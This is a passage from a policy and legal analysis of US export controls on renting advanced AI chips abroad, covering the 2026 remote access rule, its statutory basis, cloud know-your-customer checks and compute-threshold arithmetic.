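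The biggest difference between bribery and frontier AI training is how much harm one missed case can do. Scoular's bribes helped it avoid about $6.5 million in fees and other costs. Bribery does serious damage because it is so common, so governments can reduce the damage by catching some offenders and deterring the rest. A single undetected training run might produce a model that gives one state a decisive advantage or that thieves copy and misuse, and punishing the company later would not remove the model.

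Anti-bribery cases are also slow. Scoular's penalty came seven years after the last bribes, while a training run takes weeks or months. A large run should be easier to notice than a false invoice because of the hardware it needs. But the authorities would have to notice it while it was still running, and anti-bribery law offers little experience of that because investigators usually learn of a bribe long after the payment.

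## How far do US export controls reach chips rented out abroad?

Export controls apply earlier than anti-bribery law because a supplier needs a licence before it ships. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep its most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers, but for years companies understood that those buyers could rent the same chips abroad. The remote access rule changed that on 19 November 2026. Renting more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies now requires an American licence, even if the data centre is in Malaysia and its owner is Malaysian. Lawyers dispute whether Congress gave BIS the authority to do this.

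### Controls that follow the chip

US export law mostly controls goods, software and technology, which the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) call "items". BIS administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An item from the United States stays under the EAR wherever it goes and whoever owns it.

Suppose a company in California sells a server to a telecoms operator in Jakarta. The shipment is an export. If the operator later sends the server on to Singapore, that is a reexport. If the server stays in Indonesia but its user or use changes, that is an in-country transfer. The operator may need an American licence for either, even though it has no office in the United States, depending on the type of item, its destination, the recipient and the purpose. Part 744 of the EAR contains the controls that depend on purpose, known as end-use controls.

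Many advanced chips never pass through the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. BIS covers these chips through the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that under this rule, an item made entirely abroad without American parts still falls under the EAR if it is the product of certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every plant that can make advanced AI chips uses American equipment, so the EAR cover nearly every advanced AI chip. According to Morrison Foerster, the remote access rule keeps the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

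The European Community objected to this kind of reasoning in 1982, when it told the US government that goods and technology have no nationality. Companies outside the United States have since largely complied with controls based on that reasoning, probably because they want to keep buying American technology.

### Controls that follow Americans

Section 744.6 of the EAR instead restricts what "US persons" may support, a term that covers the same people and companies as in the outbound investment rule. For years the section mainly concerned weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced that US persons would also need a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China. This applied anywhere in the world, even where no item under the EAR was involved, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises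 Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) points out. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

Under international law, nationality is a much stronger basis for jurisdiction than a chip's origin. However, the 2018 Act lets BIS regulate Americans' activities only when they are related to listed subjects, chiefly nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security and intelligence services. BIS extended section 744.6 to chip production by arguing that advanced chips contribute to such weapons.

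BIS has not gone as far for AI training. In May 2025 it issued guidance that covered US persons who support the training of models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). BIS was still concerned with weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so an American engineer who flew to Kuala Lumpur to help a Chinese company train a shopping assistant would probably not break section 744.6.

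### Why renting fell outside the rules

A customer who rents chips in a data centre never takes possession of them. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to the EAR (Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reason, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

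BIS treated software the same way. A foreign customer's use of a program on an American server did not count as an export if the customer could not download the program or receive its code.

Leaving chip rental outside export controls made sense for ordinary cloud computing, where it mattered little which machine did the work, but it had an odd result once BIS began to control chips because of the models people could train on them. After October 2022, a Shanghai company needed a licence to buy one H100 but could apparently rent ten thousand of them in Johor without one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips.

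### From owning to renting, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 controls focused on what entered China, requiring licences for advanced chips going there and creating section 744.23, an end-use control on American items for supercomputers in China. Because section 744.23 depended on the supercomputer's location, it did not cover a cluster in Malaysia that served only Chinese customers.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through other countries. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for AI chips to many more destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It also required a licence for chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. On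 paper, this stopped a Chinese company from buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary without a licence. The rule did not mention renting in connection with that phrase, and in the same document BIS asked the public how it might deal with cloud services.

The next attempt, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (usually called the AI Diffusion Rule), was far more ambitious. Issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) lists its other parts, including limits on how many chips some data-centre companies could receive in each country and on where the largest approved companies could place their computing power.

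For training abroad, the most interesting part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* was its control on model weights. It applied to the most advanced models whose weights were private, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The rule also created a foreign direct product rule for weights, which could bring weights produced abroad under American export law because a company had trained them on controlled chips. No supplier state had claimed so much authority over a training run before. A Chinese company that trained such a model in Johor, for example, would have needed an American licence to copy the weights home.

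The United States never used that authority. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it stifled innovation and was too complicated. The text stayed in the regulations until the remote access rule formally removed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this also ended the control on model weights. The United States still controls who may use the chips.

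In 2025, BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with guidance. According to Mondaq, BIS warned suppliers to treat training models for companies from arms-embargoed countries as a red flag, because the models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign data-centre company that supported such uses might be added to the Entity List. Suppliers still had to judge each customer, and most Chinese developers could say they were building commercial products.

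Congress has considered a clearer answer, the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the activities that BIS may control under the 2018 Act, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The House had also passed an earlier version in 2024, which lapsed when the Senate did not act. WilmerHale still described the bill as a proposal in mid-November 2026, and it will lapse too if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

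The Bureau of Industry and Security also began to put conditions about remote users into licences. In January 2026 it set out terms for selling certain chips to China itself. The buyer must check its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and sales to China may not exceed half of the product's sales in the United States. Licence conditions on remote access are legally secure because the buyer accepts them in return for the chips. They do not affect data centres that need no licence, which in early 2026 included most data centres in Southeast Asia.

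### What the remote access rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an end-use control, section 744.24, to the EAR in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS decides on applications case by case. The rule took effect at once as an interim final rule, and BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

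A significant volume means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is equal to roughly 760 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

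Every large case reported in the newspapers is far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta are at least seven times the threshold, and the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance plans to use through Aolani are more than a hundred times. Even the four engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives would probably have needed a licensed data centre. If each of their 300 servers held the usual eight H100s, they were at about three times the threshold.

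TPP measures speed, so the rule limits how many chips a customer may use at once but not for how long. Unlike a FLOP limit, the threshold does not cap total computation, so a customer below it can still train a fairly large model by renting for longer.

It is less clear whose chips count towards the 12 million. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. A data centre that rents 300 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups is over the threshold if BIS adds the start-ups' chips together, but under it if BIS counts each start-up separately. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other restricted customers, which suggests that the firm expects BIS to count those customers together.

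**Linked data centres.** Data centres count as one if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several linked buildings. But the rule does not seem to combine the chips one customer rents from unconnected providers. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of five providers and stay under the threshold every time, though it would struggle to train a single large model on chips so far apart.

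The rule covers customers that are companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba is a restricted customer even if it has its own managers and its own data centre contract.

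Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted group more broadly, as including companies owned or controlled by people or entities in those countries. BIS expects suppliers to ask about ownership, but its explanation of the licence requirement refers only to headquarters. The difference matters for companies like Manus, because a start-up that moved its headquarters to Singapore and had no Chinese parent would fall outside the headquarters test even if its Chinese founders kept most of the shares.

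The rule also applies when a Chinese company gets access to a cluster through a reseller. This matters for Tencent, which reportedly deals with the Japanese provider Datasection through a third party. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule's reach depends on what the direct customer does with the chips, as well as who that customer is. If a Thai company rented the chips and trained a model for a Chinese client, the data centre would be providing computing power "for" the Chinese client. If the rule covered only tenants, a developer could avoid it by paying somebody else to do the training.

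Under the EAR, a supplier "knows" about a prohibited use if it is aware that such use is highly probable. A supplier that ships without a licence must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

Section 744.24 can also apply to chips already abroad, even years after a legal sale. If a Malaysian data centre buys 5,000 chips to serve local banks, loses those customers and offers the chips to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator needs its own licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty. The usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American content does not apply, so building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the licence requirement.

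Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", an unusual consequence for breaking a licence rule. BIS has leverage because it can refuse to approve the next shipment, even though it can't send an inspector into a data centre in Johor without Malaysia's permission.

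**Recommendation systems.** Companies do not need a licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. A company that uses the exception must report it, and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that it excludes systems that incorporate generative models. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large recommendation systems, so they could benefit a lot from the exception. Whether it applies depends on what the tenant runs. The same chips can recommend videos or train a chatbot, so the data centre would have to detect when a tenant switches from one to the other.

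### Five countries and the United Arab Emirates

Under the second part of the rule, sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence regardless of the customer, because BIS thinks chips sent there are too likely to be diverted to unauthorised users. A Malaysian hospital group that wanted a few advanced chips for its own use could need one. The Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

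The five-country duty does not apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Katten notes that these companies must report monthly instead. The exemption gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage over Malaysian ones in Malaysia, but it doesn't excuse them from section 744.24. Oracle can apparently bring chips to its Johor cluster without the new destination licence, but it still needs a licence if it rents ByteDance more than the threshold.

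BIS also warned host countries that it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status for the country under the export rules, or bans on particular companies. The rule does not oblige Malaysia to do anything, but its government now has a strong reason to care who rents computers in Johor.

Law firms disagree about whether the rule creates a new licence duty for the United Arab Emirates, where several very large AI data centres are planned. Holland & Knight says it does, with an exception for transactions between preapproved entities, while most other firms mention only the five countries. BIS's explanation of the rule supports a middle position, since it names only the five as additions and says they come on top of "the current license requirements".

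Those current requirements already cover the Emirates. The country is in Country Group D:4, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses for missile-related concerns, and BIS confirms in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* that its 2023 controls on AI chips extended to that group. The Diffusion Rule had replaced those controls with a worldwide licence requirement, and Morrison Foerster reads the new rule as restoring them. Sending advanced chips to the Emirates therefore requires a licence under the 2023 rule unless an exception applies, although the Emirates are not among the five countries on the new list. Emirati companies are also not restricted customers, because the Emirates are not in the arms-embargo group.

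### Chips inside the United States

A Chinese developer that can no longer rent enough chips in Malaysia could try renting them in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. Chips that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia go through none of these steps. BIS's summary refers to "overseas data centers", and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as applying to operators at non-US data centres.

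This gap is odd, because a country that wants to limit its rivals' training would normally start with its own data centres, and the United States has far more authority in Virginia, where it is the host state, than in Johor. The gap exists because BIS built the rule on export law, and an export has to cross a border. Other controls might still apply in some cases, such as section 744.6 if the American provider knows that the customer is working for Chinese military intelligence. But an ordinary commercial training run in Virginia for a Chinese company appears to need no licence, however large it is.

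The Remote Access Security Act could have closed this gap if BIS had chosen to use it that way, since access from abroad to a chip in Virginia crosses a border. Without the Act, the government would have to use other powers over American cloud companies, such as requiring them to identify and report certain customers.

### Whether the statute allows it

The 2018 Act gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Critics of the rule argue that renting out a chip is none of these. WilmerHale says that BIS now appears to regulate a service that non-American companies provide, and that this is a significant exception to BIS's own widely cited advice. The firm also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law, and that the current Congress has described the bill as expanding BIS's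 authority.

BIS responds that the rule still regulates the hardware. This argument is more convincing in some situations than in others.

BIS has its strongest case when the chips are part of a new shipment. If Nvidia sends servers to Malaysia and knows that a Chinese company will use them, a physical item crosses a border, and the Act clearly allows BIS to restrict exports because of their intended use. BIS has done this for decades with items for missiles and nuclear weapons. It doesn't matter much that the Chinese company will only log in from Beijing.

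Export controls are harder to apply when a data centre changes customers. Nothing crosses a border when the Malaysian operator replaces its bank customers with a Chinese developer. BIS can rely on the Act's definition of an in-country transfer, which is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. A Chinese developer running a training job on the chips looks like a new end user in the everyday sense. But BIS's advice on cloud computing assumed that a cloud customer is not an end user of the chip. Otherwise, every cloud company that accepted a new customer abroad would be making a transfer, and BIS has never treated ordinary cloud services that way.

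The case for applying the controls is weakest when a data centre has served the same Chinese customer since 2024 and continues to do so. Neither the use nor the user changes after the rule takes effect, so the operator appears to make no transfer. That may be why BIS threatens these data centres with restrictions on future shipments, which it can impose even if the operator has broken no law.

The history of the Remote Access Security Act gives the critics only limited support, because agencies often ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have, and American courts are wary of reading much into a bill that Congress has not passed. But courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo. A judge would decide independently what "transfer" means, and BIS's own earlier advice would weaken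 its case.

The courts may not rule on this for some time. Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual procedures for challenging federal regulations in court, so a company would probably have to wait until BIS penalised it, or argue that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers. Nvidia, Oracle and the Malaysian operators depend on BIS for licences, which gives them a reason to negotiate rather than sue. WilmerHale reads BIS's statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council as a sign that officials were split on whether to issue it. A later administration could agree with those who had doubts and withdraw the rule.

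### Was renting illegal all along?

BIS also argues that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since the October 2023 rule, because a chip sent to a Malaysian data centre to serve a Chinese company is exported "for an entity" in China. National Law Review somewhat sarcastically describes this as a prohibition that had existed for years without anyone noticing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier data-centre projects significant but contestable.

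Almost everything BIS did after 2023 suggests that it thought renting was legal, although the wording of the 2023 rule can be read as banning it. BIS chose the broad word "for" over "to", and Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that the headquarters test, which BIS repeated in its May 2026 guidance, remained fully in force throughout. But that guidance concerned companies that received chips. BIS didn't withdraw its cloud advice after 2023, and it asked the public how to regulate cloud services, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had just banned the most important ones. In 2025 it treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of weapons work, which would be pointless if the training itself were forbidden. The new rule's 90-day grace period is also hard to reconcile with the data centres having broken the law for three years.

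The civil penalty for each violation of the 2018 Act can reach twice the value of the transaction, and the government normally has five years to bring a case. For Aivres' sale to Indosat, worth about $100 million, the theoretical maximum would be about $200 million, although the chips went to an Indonesian company and lawyers at the time considered the arrangement legal. American courts generally refuse to uphold penalties when an agency gave no fair warning of its interpretation, so a company that can produce BIS's old advice would have a good defence. Even if BIS doesn't intend to penalise anyone, the claim gives it leverage, because a data centre operator that wants a licence by February will be reluctant to argue about what it did in 2024.

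### A limit that depends on American chips

ByteDance and Aolani now need US permission for their project, although the United States is not the home state, the provider's state or the host state. If BIS refuses a licence, Aolani must choose between its Chinese customer and its supply of American chips. A supplier state can evidently restrict another state's companies in a third country without proving that it has authority over them. The rule puts duties on the companies that sell and hold the chips, not on ByteDance, which has far less to lose.

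This works only as long as the data centre needs American technology. A Malaysian operator that filled its building with Huawei's Ascend processors would have little reason to fear losing Nvidia shipments. The United States claims some authority even there. In May 2025 it issued guidance that using Ascend chips "risks violating" the EAR, according to Mondaq, because BIS presumes that their production involved American technology without the necessary licence. The same reasoning lets BIS reach chips that foreign companies design and have made in Taiwan, and the remote access rule tightens the checks that chip plants must make on those designers. But a legal claim over a Huawei chip in Johor gives the United States much less leverage than control over an Nvidia chip that has not yet arrived there.

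Other governments could not easily copy the rule, because few countries supply anything that every advanced data centre needs. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea do, but they would have to act through their own export laws. A rival of the United States would have no similar way to stop an American company from training a model in Malaysia.

The rule also depends little on the size of the model being trained. A French, Emirati or American company may rent any number of chips in Sydney, where the new destination duty doesn't apply, while a Chinese company needs a licensed data centre to rent more than a few hundred. Supplier states could use the chip supply to enforce a limit on everyone if they attached the same conditions to every customer. So far the US has used it only against companies from countries it regards as adversaries, and has changed the terms several times since 2022.

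## What must, and can, a cloud provider know about its customers?

The remote access rule depends on data centres knowing who their tenants are and how many chips each one uses. To enforce a limit on training, a government would also need to know how much computation went into a run. Providers can estimate that from their billing records. But they may not know which company is behind a customer, and no law in force appears to require them to report large training runs to a government. Most proposals for such a law copy the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks must carry out.

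### How banks check their customers

When a Singaporean company opens an account at a New York bank, the bank asks for its name, address and registration number and verifies them. The bank must also identify the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Under an American rule in force since 2018, these are everyone who holds at least 25% of the company, directly or through other companies, and one person with significant responsibility for running it (Holland & Knight, *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions*, 2026). The bank records each person's name, date of birth, address and identification number.

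Once the account is open, the bank checks whether the payments fit the business the customer described. It must report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, without telling the customer. Banks also report all cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a larger sum to avoid the report commits a crime.

The 25% rule misses owners with smaller stakes. If five partners each own 20% of a company, the bank has to name only the person who runs it. Banks also rely on each other's checks. Denmark's Danske Bank pleaded guilty in 2022 to deceiving American banks about the controls at its Estonian branch, whose customers had moved about $160 billion through those American banks.

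On 17 November 2026, a day after BIS released the remote access rule, FinCEN proposed relaxing its own rule so that banks would no longer have to collect ownership details every time an existing customer opens another account. Banks could also get the details from a third party, as long as the customer certified that they were accurate.

### From hackers to AI models

The American attempt to bring such checks to the cloud began as a measure against hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. In a letter to Congress, the White House (2021) described the order as a use of emergency economic powers.

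The department asked for comments that September and received 21. The comments showed that providers had no common set of questions for customers and normally required only an email address and a means of payment, according to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A customer that reserves thousands of chips for several years presumably faces far more questions, if only because the provider wants to be sure of getting paid.

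Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a know-your-customer scheme for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Microsoft and some researchers had already suggested such checks. Under the scheme, providers would check customers whose total computation passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers that matched high-risk profiles set by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme, and the threshold would change as training became more efficient.

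Egan and Heim argued mainly that a government can control rented chips more precisely than sold ones. A seller can't take a chip back, but a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut it off at any time. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which they thought would take business from American companies and push Chinese firms towards Chinese chips. The argument is strongest when the provider answers to the government that wants control, but in most of the documented cases the provider was Indonesian, Malaysian or Japanese.

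President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 added AI to the earlier plan. The Commerce Department was to require American providers to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Until the department defined such models, the order covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second, the capacity of about 100,000 H100s. Even the 36,000 B200s that ByteDance plans to use in Malaysia would fall just short, at about 8 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second.

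### The proposal of January 2024

Under the proposal BIS published on 29 January 2024, American providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logged in from. They would also have had to identify beneficial owners, using the same 25% test as banks. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the resulting duties to check, monitor and report significant.

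The identity checks covered foreign customers of any size, including a student renting one small server. In practice a provider would have had to ask all its customers where they came from, because it could not otherwise tell which were foreign. A provider could apply for an exemption if it had a good programme for preventing abuse.

The reporting duty would have applied only to large AI models. Within 15 days of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train one, the provider would have had to tell the department who the customer was and how many operations the run was expected to use. The report would also have covered the run's start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures to protect the weights. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to check their customers and send similar reports through the American provider, which would have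 had to stop supplying any reseller that refused.

These duties would not have covered most of the training abroad known today. Aolani, Datasection and Indosat are not American, and they supply chips in their own projects instead of reselling an American cloud service. Oracle's cluster in Johor is the known case most likely to have come under the rule. Even there, coverage could have depended on which Oracle company signed the contract, since the industry had argued that foreign subsidiaries should not count as American.

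The proposal never became law. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, still described the proposal as pending. In the same month, a White House notice continuing a national emergency listed the 2021 order among the emergency's measures, so the department probably still has authority to require the identity checks.

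The Commerce Department does not seem to be using that authority. Its 2026 regulatory agenda, as summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, doesn't list the proposal as in progress, completed or withdrawn. The agenda does include a rule on the risks of certain transactions involving data centres, but the department doesn't expect to act on it within a year.

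California came closer to a law that also covered American customers. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of very large computing clusters to check any customer that bought enough compute to train a model the bill covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Checks two layers deep

BIS has since extended customer checks to foreign data centres by requiring chip sellers to keep records under the remote access rule. National Law Review (2026) calls this due diligence "two layers deep", because the seller must know its customer's customers.

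The data centre's checks must cover "direct or indirect ownership or control" by people or companies in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. This phrase appears to set no minimum ownership share, so the checks may have to go further than a bank's. BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

Exporters already had some know-your-customer guidance from BIS, which lists red flags such as a buyer who declines installation and testing that the price includes. Without a red flag, an exporter could generally accept what a customer said about itself. Under the remote access rule, the seller has to ask in every case. If the data centre won't answer and the seller goes ahead anyway, BIS will presume that the seller knew of a forbidden use. Katten advises companies that finance data centres to review their position too, so a bank may ask about the tenants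 of a building it has lent money for.

This arrangement reaches providers that the 2024 proposal would have missed, but it gives the US government less information. Sellers keep the records, and BIS sees them only if it asks or if someone applies for a licence. Nobody has to report a training run or count its FLOP. A data centre operator has little reason to ask much about a tenant with no connection to a restricted country.

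The seller has a commercial interest in accepting a weak answer, since a strong one may lose it the sale. It also relies on the data centre's account of customers it has never met, much as American banks relied on Danske's. The seller and the banks both face penalties if they ignore a warning sign, but a false answer that looks plausible might get past them.

### What a provider can see without reading its customer's data

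A provider knows which account rented the machines, who paid, how many chips the customer had and for how many hours, because it needs this information to send a bill. Egan and Heim chose total computation as the basis for their threshold partly because a provider can estimate FLOP from the chip-hours on a bill.

A large bill doesn't show what the customer was doing, because running a popular chatbot can use as many chips as training one. The pattern of network traffic often helps distinguish the two. During training, each chip processes its share of the data and then combines its results with those of the other chips before the next step, so the traffic between chips is heavy and regular, and may stay that way for weeks. When a finished model answers users, smaller groups of chips process separate requests, and the load rises and falls with the time of day.

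*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim, Egan and six colleagues published in 2024, concludes that providers could probably develop ways to tell training from other work and to measure the compute a job used, without reading confidential data. It does not claim that a reliable method already exists, and it lists deliberately disguised workloads as an unsolved problem. Training has since become harder to recognise because developers now spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of that computation resembles answering users' requests.

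How much a provider can see also depends on the contract. A company that rents out virtual machines controls the software underneath them and can take detailed measurements. If a tenant leases a whole data centre and installs its own software, the owner may see little beyond the electricity use and the network traffic leaving the building.

Without access to a customer's code and data, even a well-placed provider can't learn what data a model is training on or whether the developer tested it for dangerous abilities. It couldn't tell, for example, whether a model falls under the stricter threshold that the American outbound investment rule sets for models trained mainly on biological sequences. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that "confidential computing" could eventually help. Chips with this feature keep data encrypted while processing it and can produce a signed record of which program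 they ran, so a customer might prove a fact about its model without revealing the rest.

The authors describe four roles for providers:

- They can protect models and data from theft.
- They can keep records of who used how much compute.
- They can verify customers' identities and some of what they say about their work.
- They can cut off a customer that breaks the rules.

Airlines do something similar when they check passengers' identities, keep passenger lists and refuse boarding to some people. The paper also recommends recording domestic customers who train at the frontier, and treating a company that trains in its own data centres as its own customer. Without the second measure, the checks would miss developers such as Google that run their own cloud.

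### From chips and days to FLOP

The remote access rule's limit on speed can be compared with the FLOP thresholds in AI laws only after converting it from TPP to operations per second. TPP is speed multiplied by the number of bits, so dividing it by 16 gives trillions of 16-bit operations per second. The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.

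Chips in a large run never sustain their top speed, because they wait for data from memory and from one another. At 35% of top speed, a customer at the threshold could do about 2.6 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds).

A larger cluster might have 15,000 B200 chips, the number Tan gives for Tencent's reported deal. Each chip has a TPP of 36,000, or 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 35% of top speed, the cluster would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 98 days. The table applies the same assumptions to other clusters, treating INF Tech's Blackwell chips as B200s.

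| Chips | Top speed, 16-bit operations a second | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP, the rule's threshold (about 330 B200s) | 7.5 × 10^17 | 441 days | 12 years |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells | 5.2 × 10^18 | 64 days | 21 months |
| 15,000 B200s | 3.4 × 10^19 | 10 days | 98 days |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s | 8.1 × 10^19 | 4 days | 41 days |

A customer just below the American licensing threshold would need well over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in both the EU's AI Act and the American ban on investing in Chinese developers. It would pass 10^24 FLOP, the investment ban's threshold for biological models, in about 44 days. In practice, it could not reach the 10^26 threshold used in California and South Korea. The American licensing rule is therefore much stricter for Chinese companies than any of the FLOP thresholds.

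The results depend on how close to top speed the chips are assumed to run. Meta reported about 40% for its Llama 3 model, and at 50% the 90-day figure rises to about 2.9 × 10^24. The number of bits used in the arithmetic matters more. Some developers now train largely with 8-bit numbers, which lets the same chips do twice as many operations, and laws with FLOP thresholds generally don't specify which kind of operation to count. Dividing TPP by 16 may also overstate the training speed of newer chips whose high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

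A provider could use the same arithmetic to rule customers out. Even at full speed, B200 chips need about 12 million chip-hours to do 10^26 16-bit operations, so a customer that has used fewer can't have trained a model with that much computation on the provider's machines in 16-bit arithmetic. The provider would need to look more closely only at the few customers above that figure, some of which would be serving users or training several smaller models.

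### Shell companies, resellers and divided runs

A provider that counts every FLOP correctly may still not know whose training run it is. A developer can rent through a company set up for the purpose, and the provider will see a real contract, a working bank account and a local director. Checks on beneficial owners are supposed to catch this, but they depend on company registers, which vary a lot between countries, and on what the customer chooses to say.

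When a data centre rents chips to a reseller, only the reseller knows who the tenant is. Legal 500 recommends that companies ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract, including whether an intermediary is training a model for somebody else. An honest reseller can answer these questions, but a data centre has few ways to detect a false answer, apart from noticing that a small trading company has rented thousands of chips for months.

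Divided runs are harder still, because every provider may have done its job properly. If a developer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly among five unconnected providers, each sees 2 × 10^25 and none sees a run above the limit. Developers can also start training a model in one place and continue in another. The EU and California count the cumulative compute behind a model, including later stages of training, but a provider that hosts only a later stage has no record of the earlier ones.

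Splitting a training run between distant data centres makes it less efficient, because the links between them are much slower than the wiring inside one, though this penalty is shrinking. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, but it owned both the buildings and the network between them, which a developer using unrelated providers would not.

A low threshold makes it much less practical to split a training run among providers. A developer would need about 50 unconnected providers to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days while staying under the American limit of 12,000,000 TPP at each one. With a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, it would need only two. A government that wants to find runs of 10^26 FLOP should therefore ask for reports at a much lower level, perhaps 10^24, and accept that most reports will concern harmless work.

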